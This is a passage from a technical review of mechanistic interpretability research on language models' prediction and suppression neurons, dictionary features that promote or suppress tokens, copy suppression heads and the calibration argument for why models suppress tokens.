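Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can occur at once. The density of prediction and suppression neurons varies a lot between models. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons per layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues put these densities at 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models.

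Lad and colleagues identify the fourth stage partly by its majority of suppression neurons, so finding that majority there doesn't confirm that the stage exists. They therefore also measured the KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) between the logit lens prediction at each layer and the model's final output. The divergence starts to fall rapidly at about the depth where prediction neurons become common, which supports the third stage. It keeps falling in the last layers, where prediction neurons become rarer, and Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may be responsible. But this is weak evidence for the fourth stage, because the divergence has to reach zero after the final layer whatever the neurons there do.

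Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons could delete features the model no longer needs, lower the probability of invalid tokens or adjust the model's confidence. The term "sharpening" doesn't describe all of these functions. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the logit lens prediction rises in the final layers, meaning the distribution becomes flatter. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a correction of overconfident predictions.

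### What deleting and swapping layers shows

The paper's title refers to another set of experiments, on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Lad and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped two adjacent layers. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

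The first layer was an exception, since deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions. Swapping the last layer with the one before it was similarly harmful in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues later say in general terms that removing or moving the last layer breaks the model, which doesn't match what they report for GPT-2.

We would expect this robustness if ensembles of prediction neurons were spread across layers, since deleting one layer would remove only part of each ensemble, but it isn't specific evidence for them. Deleting a layer also removes its attention heads and thousands of other neurons, and models also cope well with the loss of layers before the midpoint, where prediction neurons are scarce. Lad and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to the residual stream, which lets information bypass any layer, and they suspect that dropout during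 training made GPT-2 more robust than Pythia.

The damage from removing or moving a layer at the end of Pythia is just as hard to attribute to suppression neurons. The MLPs in the final layers write especially large vectors to the residual stream, so doing so changes a great deal at once. To isolate the effect of the suppression neurons, one would have to remove only those neurons.

In a smaller experiment on the neurons themselves, Lad and colleagues collected passages, half of which continue with the token "ing". They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether "ing" came next from the activations of 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that suppression neurons tend to be active just before the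 tokens they suppress.

Probes on several neurons did better than probes on one, and probes on groups of prediction neurons sometimes beat the model. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence of ensembling. It does show that the neurons carry partly different information about the next token, but a classifier with more inputs can nearly always fit at least as well, and the model may not combine the neurons as the probe does. The comparison with the model also favors the probes, because they only had to make one yes-or-no classification on balanced data, while the model has to spread its probability over the whole vocabulary.

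### Looped models

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once, and the layers near the output run last. Looped models run the same block of layers several times. Some also have layers that run once before the loop, called the prelude, and layers that run once after it, called the coda. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) counted the prediction and suppression neurons at each depth in some of these models.

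They found that the neurons are mostly in the coda, except in Ouro, which has no coda. Ouro 1.4B is a single block of 24 layers that runs four times, so its prediction and suppression neurons are in that block. In general, the neurons are distributed over the layers much as they are in ordinary models.

This is less surprising for the retrofitted Llama than for Ouro. The retrofitted Llama was made by adding loops to an existing model, and Blayney and colleagues found that it keeps the original's order of stages, with the coda handling the last one. Ouro was trained with loops from the start, so training had to determine where these neurons would be.

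Ouro uses the same weights in every loop, so its prediction and suppression neurons can act four times per token. After each of the first three loops, the model still runs through all 24 layers at least once more. Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and found that, within the later loops, accuracy starts high, drops and then recovers. They conclude that the early layers of each new loop turn the next-token prediction back into a more general representation, which the later layers convert into a prediction again.

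The lack of a coda is one explanation for this, but the training loss may be another. Blayney and colleagues mention that Ouro was trained on the sum of the losses from its loops, whereas an ordinary model's loss depends only on the final output. If each loop has to end with a usable prediction, training favours output neurons in the repeated block whether or not the model has a coda. Ouro also normalises the residual stream differently from the other models, so a fair test would need to compare versions of one model that differ only in the coda or the loss.

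## Dictionary features that promote sets of tokens

Dictionary features have many of the same patterns of logit weights as the neurons Gurnee and colleagues studied. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin looked for these patterns in SAEs they had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They arbitrarily chose to analyse layer 8 of the model's 12 layers.

### Four classes of features at layer 8

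Feature 6649's logit weights have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is typical of this layer. Its high outliers are words related to statistics, while the lowest tokens have no obvious theme. Bloom and Lin plotted the skewness of each feature's distribution against its kurtosis, coloured the points by standard deviation, and examined features that differed from this typical case. They describe four classes of such features.

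Local context features have high kurtosis, and those that also have a low standard deviation promote a single token or a small set of tokens. The most extreme ones promote closing brackets or closing quotation marks, which are likely only if the recent text contains an opening bracket or quotation mark.

Prediction features have high skewness and a standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.07. They promote sets of tokens of varying size, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs in a particular form.

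Partition features have a higher standard deviation, positive skewness and low kurtosis. The clearest examples have two separate humps. Bloom and Lin were somewhat surprised that the humps correspond to combinations of two simple properties, whether a token starts with a space and whether it starts with a capital letter.

Suppression features have negative skewness and low kurtosis. Bloom and Lin suspect these are partition features that respond to more specific contexts and so may suppress a more specific set of tokens.

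### Six features up close

Feature 4467 promotes tokens without a leading space, as Bloom and Lin showed by plotting the logit weights of tokens with and without one separately. Since most words in running text start with a space, the feature makes it more likely that the current word continues or that punctuation comes next. The feature's Neuronpedia page gives little idea of this. GPT-2 has about 17,000 tokens without a leading space. If a feature raises all of them by similar amounts, small differences determine which ten rank highest, and those ten may have nothing else in common.

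For feature 89, the list of top tokens was misleading in a different way, because it suggested that the feature promotes pairs of capital letters with a leading space. The enrichment test, which checks whether a chosen set of tokens ranks high, gave a high score to the set of all 2,775 tokens in capitals, and the distribution of the weights was consistent with this. Bloom and Lin then looked at texts in which the feature is active. The feature seemed to lower the model's loss before tokens in capitals generally, which supports the broader description.

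Feature 5382's enrichment score for verbs ending in "-ing" was the highest of all. The tokens in the test set with very low weights were words the automatic tagger had mislabeled, such as "String", so the feature separates "-ing" verbs from other words more accurately than the tagger's list does.

Feature 18006 scored well for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which are often spelled the same. Bloom and Lin did not compare verbs whose two forms differ, so the feature may promote past forms in general or mainly one of the two.

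The enrichment score first made feature 2896 look, wrongly, like a feature that promotes boys' names. Bloom and Lin had tested 5,000 features on the 300 most common boys' names and the 300 most common girls' names, and this feature scored high only for the boys' names. However, the names on that list were not its most promoted tokens. Titles such as "Mr" also ranked high, and the ten most suppressed tokens were mostly related to women. In example texts, the feature was often active on punctuation after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his".

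A better description might be that the feature makes male words more likely and female words less likely when the text is about a man. Boys' names rank high, so the score was accurate, but the test included no other male words. The weights also lack negative skewness, so a skewness-based search for suppression features would have missed the suppressed female words.

Feature 18206 promotes girls' names, including some outside the 300, such as " Nicole" and " Louise". It is often active on girls' names, especially on the second token of a name that the tokenizer splits. For example, GPT-2 splits "Carole" into " Car" and "ole", and the feature is active on this "ole" but not on "ole" alone.

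This feature may not be an output feature. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so a direction that marks the current token as a girl's name will also have high logit weights on girls' names. After "Carole", the next token is more likely to be a surname or a verb than another first name, so promoting first names would rarely improve the prediction. Bloom and Lin lean towards thinking that the feature records which name the tokens form, but consider the question open.

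The six examples show that such features exist, but not how common they are. Bloom and Lin did not count the features in each class or set exact thresholds, and they studied only this layer in detail. They ran the enrichment tests only on the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, which favours features that promote a set over features that suppress one. They also list as a limitation that logit weights leave out the effects of later layers.

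### How the classes differ from the neuron classes

Bloom and Lin use three of Gurnee and colleagues' names, but their classes are not the same.

| Effect on the vocabulary | Neurons (Gurnee and colleagues) | Layer-8 features (Bloom and Lin) |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one token or very few | Prediction: high kurtosis, positive skewness | Local context: high kurtosis, low standard deviation |
| Raises a larger set | Prediction, if kurtosis is high | Prediction: high skewness, standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 |
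| Lowers a small set | Suppression: high kurtosis, negative skewness | No class |
| Lowers a large set | No separate class | Suppression: negative skewness, low kurtosis |
| Splits the vocabulary | Partition: high variance | Partition: higher standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis |

The two suppression classes differ most, and the size of the suppressed set could explain why. Suppose a feature lowers a fraction p of the vocabulary by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. Then:

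skewness = −(1 − 2p) / square root of (p(1 − p))

kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

If the feature lowers GPT-2's 529 punctuation tokens, about 1% of the vocabulary, the skewness is −9.6 and the kurtosis is 93. If it lowers the 16,777 tokens that start with a capital letter, about a third of the vocabulary, the skewness is −0.7 and the kurtosis is 1.5. The kurtosis falls below the normal distribution's 3 once the set exceeds about 21% of the vocabulary. Random variation among the weights would bring both kurtosis values closer to 3, but the larger set's would still be lower.

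Bloom and Lin's suppression features seem to lower a large part of the vocabulary, while Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons lower small sets, such as tokens with an open parenthesis. Lowering a third of the vocabulary has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the other two thirds by the same amount, which is one reason to doubt that Bloom and Lin's suppression features are distinct from partition features.

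Bloom and Lin do not describe a class of features that matches the suppression neurons. Such features may still exist at layer 8, since nobody counted them. They might also be more common later in the model. In GPT2-medium, suppression neurons become common only at the very end, and the residual stream at layer 8 of 12 does not include the last layers' output. A fair comparison would apply the same thresholds to neurons and features from the same layer.

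### "Say X" features in attribution graphs

Logit weights show which tokens a feature would promote if it were active. To find out what activates it on a particular prompt, researchers can trace its connections to other features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a method for this.

They use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each layer. A feature's logit weights are the sum of its decoder vectors multiplied by the unembedding.

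For a given prompt, the method produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likeliest next tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The strength of the connection from feature s to a later feature t is:

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight measures how well what s writes matches what t reads, including paths through attention heads that carry information to another position. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt, so a feature's input is the sum of its incoming connections. A graph can have millions of connections, but pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour the graph explains by only 20%.

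Ameisen and colleagues call a feature an output feature if it promotes a specific token or a group of closely related tokens, and they label it "say X". They find such features mostly in late layers. For example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and a feature in layer 16 promotes "dag" more than any other token. The texts that activate this feature most strongly include mentions of the Mesdag museum, the Riksdag and a coating called Aquadag. The only obvious link between them is that the next token is "dag".

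Other features need more interpretation. *Circuit Tracing* describes one that promotes the names of sports, but a reader has to recognise "lac" as the first token of "lacrosse" to see this. When the feature is active, the next token often isn't a sport, but it usually could be. Another feature is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D, and many, but not all, of the tokens it promotes have D as their second letter. *Circuit Tracing* also reports that logit weights are harder to interpret for features further from the last layer.

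A feature can represent a word without promoting it as the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The first line ends in "grab it", and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" are already active on the line break, where the next token is the first word of the second line. At the end of the second line, these features help activate separate "say rabbit" features, which promote the word.

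Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a more general definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal notes. If X is a feature that detects something, say(X) is the feature that makes the model produce an output that would activate X. He suggests that, for single tokens, the embedding vectors are roughly the X features of very early layers and the unembedding vectors are roughly the say(X) features of very late layers. In a model with tied embeddings, the embedding and unembedding vectors are the same, which is the difficulty with feature 18206.

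### The capital of Texas

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. The researchers grouped features that play similar roles and found the following steps in the graph:

1. Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas.
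2. Separately, features for "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features both raise the logit of "Austin" directly. They also activate "say Austin" features, which raise it further.
4. A weaker-sounding but real shortcut also runs from the "Dallas" features straight to the "say Austin" features.

The labels in this graph depend on more than the promoted tokens. One "say Austin" feature is active on various landmarks in central Texas, so the texts that activate it would alone suggest a feature about the region. The researchers put it in the "say Austin" group because it promotes "Austin" most strongly and because of its role in this graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* cautions that the top tokens of earlier features are often uninformative, since those features mainly affect the output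 through other features.

The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the model itself. They set the activations of one group at a time to a negative multiple of their normal values and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that inhibiting the "Dallas" features made the Texas and "say Austin" features less active but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. The model still named state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features instead made the model continue with something other than a capital. The "say a capital" features thus make capitals likely as a class, while information about Texas determines which one the model outputs.

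In a further experiment, they inhibited the Texas features and activated features for another place that they had found using similar prompts. The table shows how strongly they activated the new features and what the model then ranked first.

| New features | Strength | Top output |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
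| China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

Features for places other than US states had to be injected more strongly to change the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for this prompt.

These results are good evidence that the groups affect the output as their labels suggest. They are less informative about how much each group normally contributes, because setting a feature to a negative activation does more than remove it. The changes in other features are weaker evidence than the changes in output, because the method holds earlier layers at fixed values, so some of the effects on features match the graph by construction. The example is also a selected success, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

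### Examples from open transcoders

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude, but they can run similar ones on open models. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs from such transcoders and lets users set feature values and see how the output changes.

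*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) examined attribution graphs for several prompts, including the Dallas prompt and its counterpart about Oakland and Sacramento. Early features often remained relevant when the prompt named a different entity, with a transfer rate of 64% and a mean layer of 6.3. "Say X" features, which specialised in promoting outputs, had a mean layer of 16.4. This matches the order in Anthropic's graphs, but the evidence comes from only four families of prompts, three of which resemble Anthropic's examples. A "say Austin" feature would also stop mattering when the answer becomes Sacramento, as one would expect.

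Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma have tied embeddings, so the problem with feature 18206 can arise in them too. A list of promoted names or places is therefore not enough to identify a "say X" feature. Researchers also need to check that the feature is active where those tokens are plausible next tokens, or that changing its activation changes the output.

### One feature for several neurons, or several features for one set

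Gurnee and colleagues proposed ensembles of neurons, such as a group of year neurons. A dictionary could represent this group with one feature that promotes years, or with several features for different contexts or groups of years.

There are reasons to expect a single feature. Dunefsky and colleagues note that interpretable features are typically linear combinations of very many neurons. Training also favours sparse solutions. If nine neurons are always active together in fixed proportions, one active feature can write their combined output, where the dictionary might otherwise use nine. A cross-layer transcoder can do this even if the neurons are in different layers.

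However, if the neurons are active in different contexts, one feature can't reproduce their separate activations, and a large dictionary has room for several features. In the Texas example, this seems to be why the "say a capital" group contains features that differ in both their promoted tokens and their contexts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes three of them. One promotes US state capitals. Another mainly promotes the capitals of countries but is most active in lists of US states and their capitals. A third often becomes active just before the capital of a country, although its most promoted tokens seem unrelated to capitals.

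In the acronym example, some features promote tokens that start with D, others promote tokens with A in the second position, and others promote "DAG" as a whole. *Circuit Tracing* reports that when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the word "Group", the 18-layer model gave "ADA" a probability of 85% in place of "DAG". It also gave some probability to "DAM" and "DAN", which keep the first two letters of "DAG".

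Features can also combine by contributing different information about the answer, unlike the neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' proposed ensembles, which all estimate the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues find that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses some features for sums that end in 5 and others for sums near 92. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the logit of every number ending in 5, and another adds 2 to the logit of every number from 88 to 97. The logit of 95 then rises by 4, and no other number's logit rises by more than 2.

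These examples show that several features often share a role on a prompt, but how those features relate to ensembles of neurons appears to be untested. One could test this by finding a group of year neurons in GPT2-medium, training transcoders of several sizes on their layers, and counting the features that promote years. If the count stayed small as the dictionaries grew, this would suggest that features merge the neurons. If it kept rising, it would depend at least partly on dictionary size and would be weak evidence of how many units the model itself uses.

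## Why models suppress tokens and how a dictionary shows it

Suppose a model gives year tokens a combined probability of 30% in certain contexts, but a year follows only 15% of the time. A component that lowers the logits of years in those contexts will improve the model's predictions on average, even though it makes them worse whenever the next token is a year.

### The calibration argument

If we only ask whether the next token is a year, and years follow at rate p while the model gives them probability q, then:

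expected loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q equals p, meaning the model is calibrated. To lower q from 30% to 15%, the log odds of a year must fall from ln(0.30/0.70), about −0.85, to ln(0.15/0.85), about −1.73. A component can do this by lowering the logit of every year by 0.89.

| Next token | Share of contexts | Loss before (nats) | Loss after (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
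| A year | 15% | 1.20 | 1.90 | +0.69 |
| Anything else | 85% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| Average | | 0.484 | 0.423 | −0.061 |

The loss rises a lot in a few contexts and falls slightly in many, so ranking these contexts by the size of the change puts only harmful cases at the top.

Looking at the texts where the component is most active can be just as misleading. Suppression neurons are often active just before the tokens they suppress, so the strongest examples for a component that suppresses years probably include many where a year follows. Suppose that in the 20 strongest examples the model gives years a probability of 80%, and a year follows in 12 of them. Lowering the logits of years by 0.98 corrects the probability to 60% and reduces the average loss from 0.78 to 0.67. But in those 12 examples the component lowers the probability of the correct token, so a reader would probably conclude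 that it makes predictions worse.

The correction has to happen in the right contexts. When the model starts by giving years a 30% probability, lowering their logits by 0.89 helps only if years follow less than about 22% of the time.

This argument explains why a correction is useful, but not why the model needs a separate component for it, since the model could promote years less in the first place. One possible reason is that later layers have more information. For example, years might follow the word "in" 30% of the time overall but only 15% of the time in sentences about sport. An early component might promote years based on the overall rate, and a later layer that has identified the topic can then lower their probability.

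### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case of suppression is in an attention head. Each attention block has several heads, each with its own attention weights and output. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, or head 10.7. When the prompt is "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", copied from the context. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

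McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behavior this describes by ablating the head, replacing its output with its average over many texts. Among cases where this raised the loss, they sampled from the 5% where the head had the greatest effect. In 80% of the sample, the model had been about to repeat a token from the context, and the head attended to that token and lowered its logit. Most of the head's effect on the loss was direct.

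The head's weights show the same behaviour. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

In a further test, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output distribution. That figure somewhat overstates the role of copy suppression, since this kind of ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads. Measured by the absolute change in loss, the ablation preserved only 45% of the original head's effect.

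What triggers the head is less clear. McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention using only the residual stream's component along each token's unembedding vector, and this preserved just 25% of the head's effect.

The calibration argument explains why head 10.7 looked harmful in earlier research. One common test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Some heads copy "Mary" to the output, and head 10.7 lowers its score, though not enough to change the top prediction. Copying is right in this test but often wrong in ordinary text. Even in ordinary text, the head makes the prediction worse almost as often as better. Frequent harm is not specific to suppression, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens.

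### Theories of why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons why training might produce heads like this.

The first is overconfidence. Raising a token from 95% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats if that token comes next. If another token comes next, the loss rises by about 1.6 nats, because the other tokens together get 1% of the probability instead of 5%. In line with this theory, head 10.7 makes the output distribution flatter and the model less overconfident, while most other heads do the opposite. (*Copy Suppression* also states that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this and is probably a slip.) But the head might reduce overconfidence without having formed for that purpose.

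The second is that early heads copy too much. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so a head that copies them is useful, but it will also copy them where they don't fit. Later heads could learn to correct this.

The third explanation applies to models with tied embeddings, where the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding tends to promote the current token as the next one. A suppressing head could counteract this. However, McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have untied embeddings, so tied embeddings can't be the whole explanation.

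Some neurons also suppress the current token. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that over 80% of the neurons that respond to particular tokens lower the logits of those same tokens. If the neurons' output directions were random, about half would do so. Voita et al. interpret this as the model explicitly removing the identity of the current token. If so, the lower logit may be a side effect of removing information that later layers no longer need, rather than a correction to the prediction.

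### Copying comes before suppression in training

If suppression corrects excessive copying, copying should appear first in training. Dahiya and Blondin's *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced both in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using prompts like the one about Mary and John.

Early in training, all three models temporarily prefer "John", the repeated name. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the smallest model prefers the right name in only 32% of prompts, when guessing would give 50%. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text keeps falling. Dahiya and Blondin ran several interventions to find out why the models prefer the repeated name.

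1. **Removing the copying.** They selected heads that seemed to favour the repeated name, then tested them on new names and sentences. They replaced the output of these heads with its average over prompts in which no name is repeated. The logit of the right name rose relative to that of the repeated name in all three models, by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 from smallest to largest. These heads were therefore making the predictions worse.
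2. **Changing the name.** They changed only the information these heads took from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting another name. The heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, which shows that they copy names.
3. **Removing the suppression.** In each fully trained model, they found the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name. Replacing it reduced the right name's lead by between 1.6 and 2.7 logits, but the models still preferred the right name in 78% to 99% of prompts. Other components must therefore contribute as well.
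4. **Transplanting the suppression.** They copied the final weights of this head into the early model and left everything else unchanged. In the smallest model, the right name went from 0.75 logits behind to 0.85 ahead. Across the three models, the transplant achieved between 35% and 68% of the improvement that the rest of training brings.

Dahiya and Blondin also followed the suppressing head through training. In the smallest model at step 2,000, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit. By step 3,000, it gave that mention 85% of its attention and was clearly suppressing the name. This is weak evidence on its own, because a head chosen for its importance at the end of training will often look less important earlier. The transplant is stronger evidence because it shows that what the head learned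 later is enough to reverse the early preference in many prompts.

The order fits the theory that suppression corrects excessive copying. Tied embeddings can't explain it in Pythia. Extreme confidence doesn't fit well either, because at step 2,000 the smallest model gives the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%. The calibration argument still applies, since even that probability is too high for a name that is almost never right in these sentences.

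Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to correct, or the order may come from the training data. They found the same order in two GPT-2 training runs, but they make the detailed claim only for the three Pythia models. They chose the suppressing heads by their effect, so these heads may not work the same way as head 10.7.

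### Two features for one direction

An attention head can promote a token in one context and suppress it in another. A neuron in the gated MLPs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models can do the same, because its activation is the product of two terms and can have either sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative.

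An ordinary dictionary feature can't both promote and suppress the same token. Its activation is never negative, so whenever it is active, its contribution to a token's logit has the same sign as its logit weight for that token. A feature that promotes years can become inactive, but it can't lower the logits of year tokens below what they would be without it. That requires another feature whose decoder vector has negative logit weights on those tokens.

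If a model both raises and lowers the logits of years along one direction d, we would expect two features with decoder vectors close to d and −d. Their logit weights would be nearly opposite, so if one feature promotes a small set of years, the other would match the definition of a suppression neuron.

Sparsity does not require this split. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that three common activation functions, ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, each combine a sparsity penalty or limit with a separate rule against negative values. It drops that rule and keeps the K activations that are largest in absolute value. In the resulting dictionary, one feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". We would have to give the sign of such a feature's activation to call it promoting or suppressing. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a similar change, on the grounds that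 splitting by sign uses two features for every two-way direction.

Opposite pairs occur in practice. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens in residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they looked for another whose encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the opposite direction. They multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two decoder vectors, so a perfectly opposite pair scores 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

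*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on the simplest case, an SAE that reconstructs a single number. The best SAE uses one feature if the number is rarely active and two features with opposite decoder vectors if it is often active. The paper also reports that these pairs disappear when activations can be negative, so they seem to result at least partly from the activation function.

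These pairs show that dictionaries split directions by sign, but many of the pairs are unrelated to suppressing tokens. For example, some of the features in Sun and colleagues' study track position in a sentence. A suppressing feature also doesn't need an exact opposite. The model might suppress years and months together in some contexts but promote only years in others.

### Cancellation in the residual stream

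What the dictionary decomposes also affects whether suppression is visible. Let v be a direction whose dot product with every year's unembedding column is 0.4, and ignore the final normalisation. Suppose an earlier layer writes 5v to the residual stream, which raises the logits of years by 2. The last MLP layer then writes −2.2v, which lowers them by 0.88, almost exactly the correction in the calibration example. The stream now contains 2.8v, and the logits of years are 1.12 higher than without either layer.

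An SAE trained on the residual stream after the last layer has to reconstruct only 2.8v. It can do this with a single feature that promotes years, active at 2.8 instead of 5. No feature in the dictionary would then look like suppression, even though the last layer suppressed years. The SAE would need a suppressing feature only if the total along v fell below the level its constant bias term already provides.

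To reconstruct −2.2v, an SAE on the last MLP's output or a transcoder for that layer needs a feature with a decoder vector close to −v. Neither would reveal copy suppression by an attention head; detecting that would require a dictionary on the attention output.

This is an inference from what each dictionary reconstructs, and we found no direct test of it. One could test it by running a residual-stream SAE and a transcoder on the same texts, choosing cases where a late MLP lowers the logits of year tokens, and checking which dictionary has an active feature with negative weights on those tokens.

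Cancellation could also happen within a layer. If one neuron writes 3v and another writes −2v, the MLP's output contains only v, which a transcoder could reproduce with one weakly active promoting feature.

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide indirect evidence that transcoders often keep neurons separate. They looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, such features make up roughly half of the active features in late layers. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder that they examined most closely, a matched neuron typically has two features, one for each sign of its activation. The two features' decoder vectors point in opposite directions, so a neuron that suppresses year tokens when its activation has one sign would probably have a feature that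 also suppresses them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski did not sort these features into promoting and suppressing ones, but they found that most features without a matching neuron did not reappear when they retrained the transcoder from a different random start. A suppressing feature without a matching neuron may therefore depend more on the transcoder's training run than on the model.

### Suppression features found so far

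The clearest examples of suppression features come from an attention dictionary. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. In layer 10 they found features that activate on earlier occurrences of a token and have strongly negative logit weights on that same token. Judging by the decoder weights, head 10.7, the copy suppression head, contributes most to these features.

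The dictionaries probably miss much of what this head does. Kissane and colleagues used prompts like the one about Mary and John and replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with the SAE's reconstruction. In the late layers, this increased the right name's lead over the wrong one. It also changed the output distribution considerably, so they don't regard the larger lead as an improvement. They suspect that the SAEs lack features for the heads that suppress the right name, but they did not investigate further.

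The size of the dictionary might explain the gap. Head 10.7 can suppress most of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and a dictionary with a separate feature for each would need tens of thousands of features for this head alone. In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found several hundred features that each promote one token, and they raise a similar concern about such features.

I have not found a count of suppression features for any dictionary. The closest is Sun and colleagues' count of features that promote or suppress tokens with the same first character. For each feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 100 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 100 with the lowest, and kept the feature if at least 90% of the tokens in either list began with the same character. This gave 114 features, but they don't report how many qualified through the list of lowest weights.

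No ablation study of suppression features has turned up either. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that ablating features tied to a single token lowers that token's logit, which is evidence that those features promote the token. Liu and Deng also ablate features, but they measure only the absolute change in the logit of the most promoted token. Neither experiment would show whether a feature suppresses tokens.

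One could test the calibration argument by ablating a suppression feature everywhere it is active, not only in its strongest examples, and measuring the loss separately when a suppressed token comes next and when none does. If the argument is right, ablation should lower the loss in the first case, raise it slightly in the second, and raise it overall.

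## Effects on the prediction that logit weights miss

A feature's logit weights describe how its decoder vector would change the prediction if later layers and the final normalisation did not respond to it. They do respond, so the actual change can be larger or smaller than the logit weights imply, or affect different tokens.

### Direct and total effect

Let h_k be the residual stream after layer k, and let F_j be what layer j adds to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the stream after the last layer L as h_k plus everything the later layers add:

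h_L = h_k + F_(k+1)(h_k) + … + F_L(h_(L−1))

If a feature adds z d to h_k, that vector remains in h_L, and multiplying it by the unembedding gives the direct effect. But the vector also changes each later layer's input, and therefore its output. The total effect includes these changes.

When z d is small, each layer responds roughly linearly, and a matrix of derivatives J describes its response. If two layers remain, with matrices J₁ and J₂, then:

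change in h_L ≈ z d + J₁ z d + J₂ z d + J₂ J₁ z d

Only the term z d is direct. With n layers remaining there are 2ⁿ − 1 indirect terms, so a feature with ten layers after it has 1,023 and a feature in the last layer has none. This count covers only one position in the text, but attention also carries the feature's output to later positions, where it can affect predictions.

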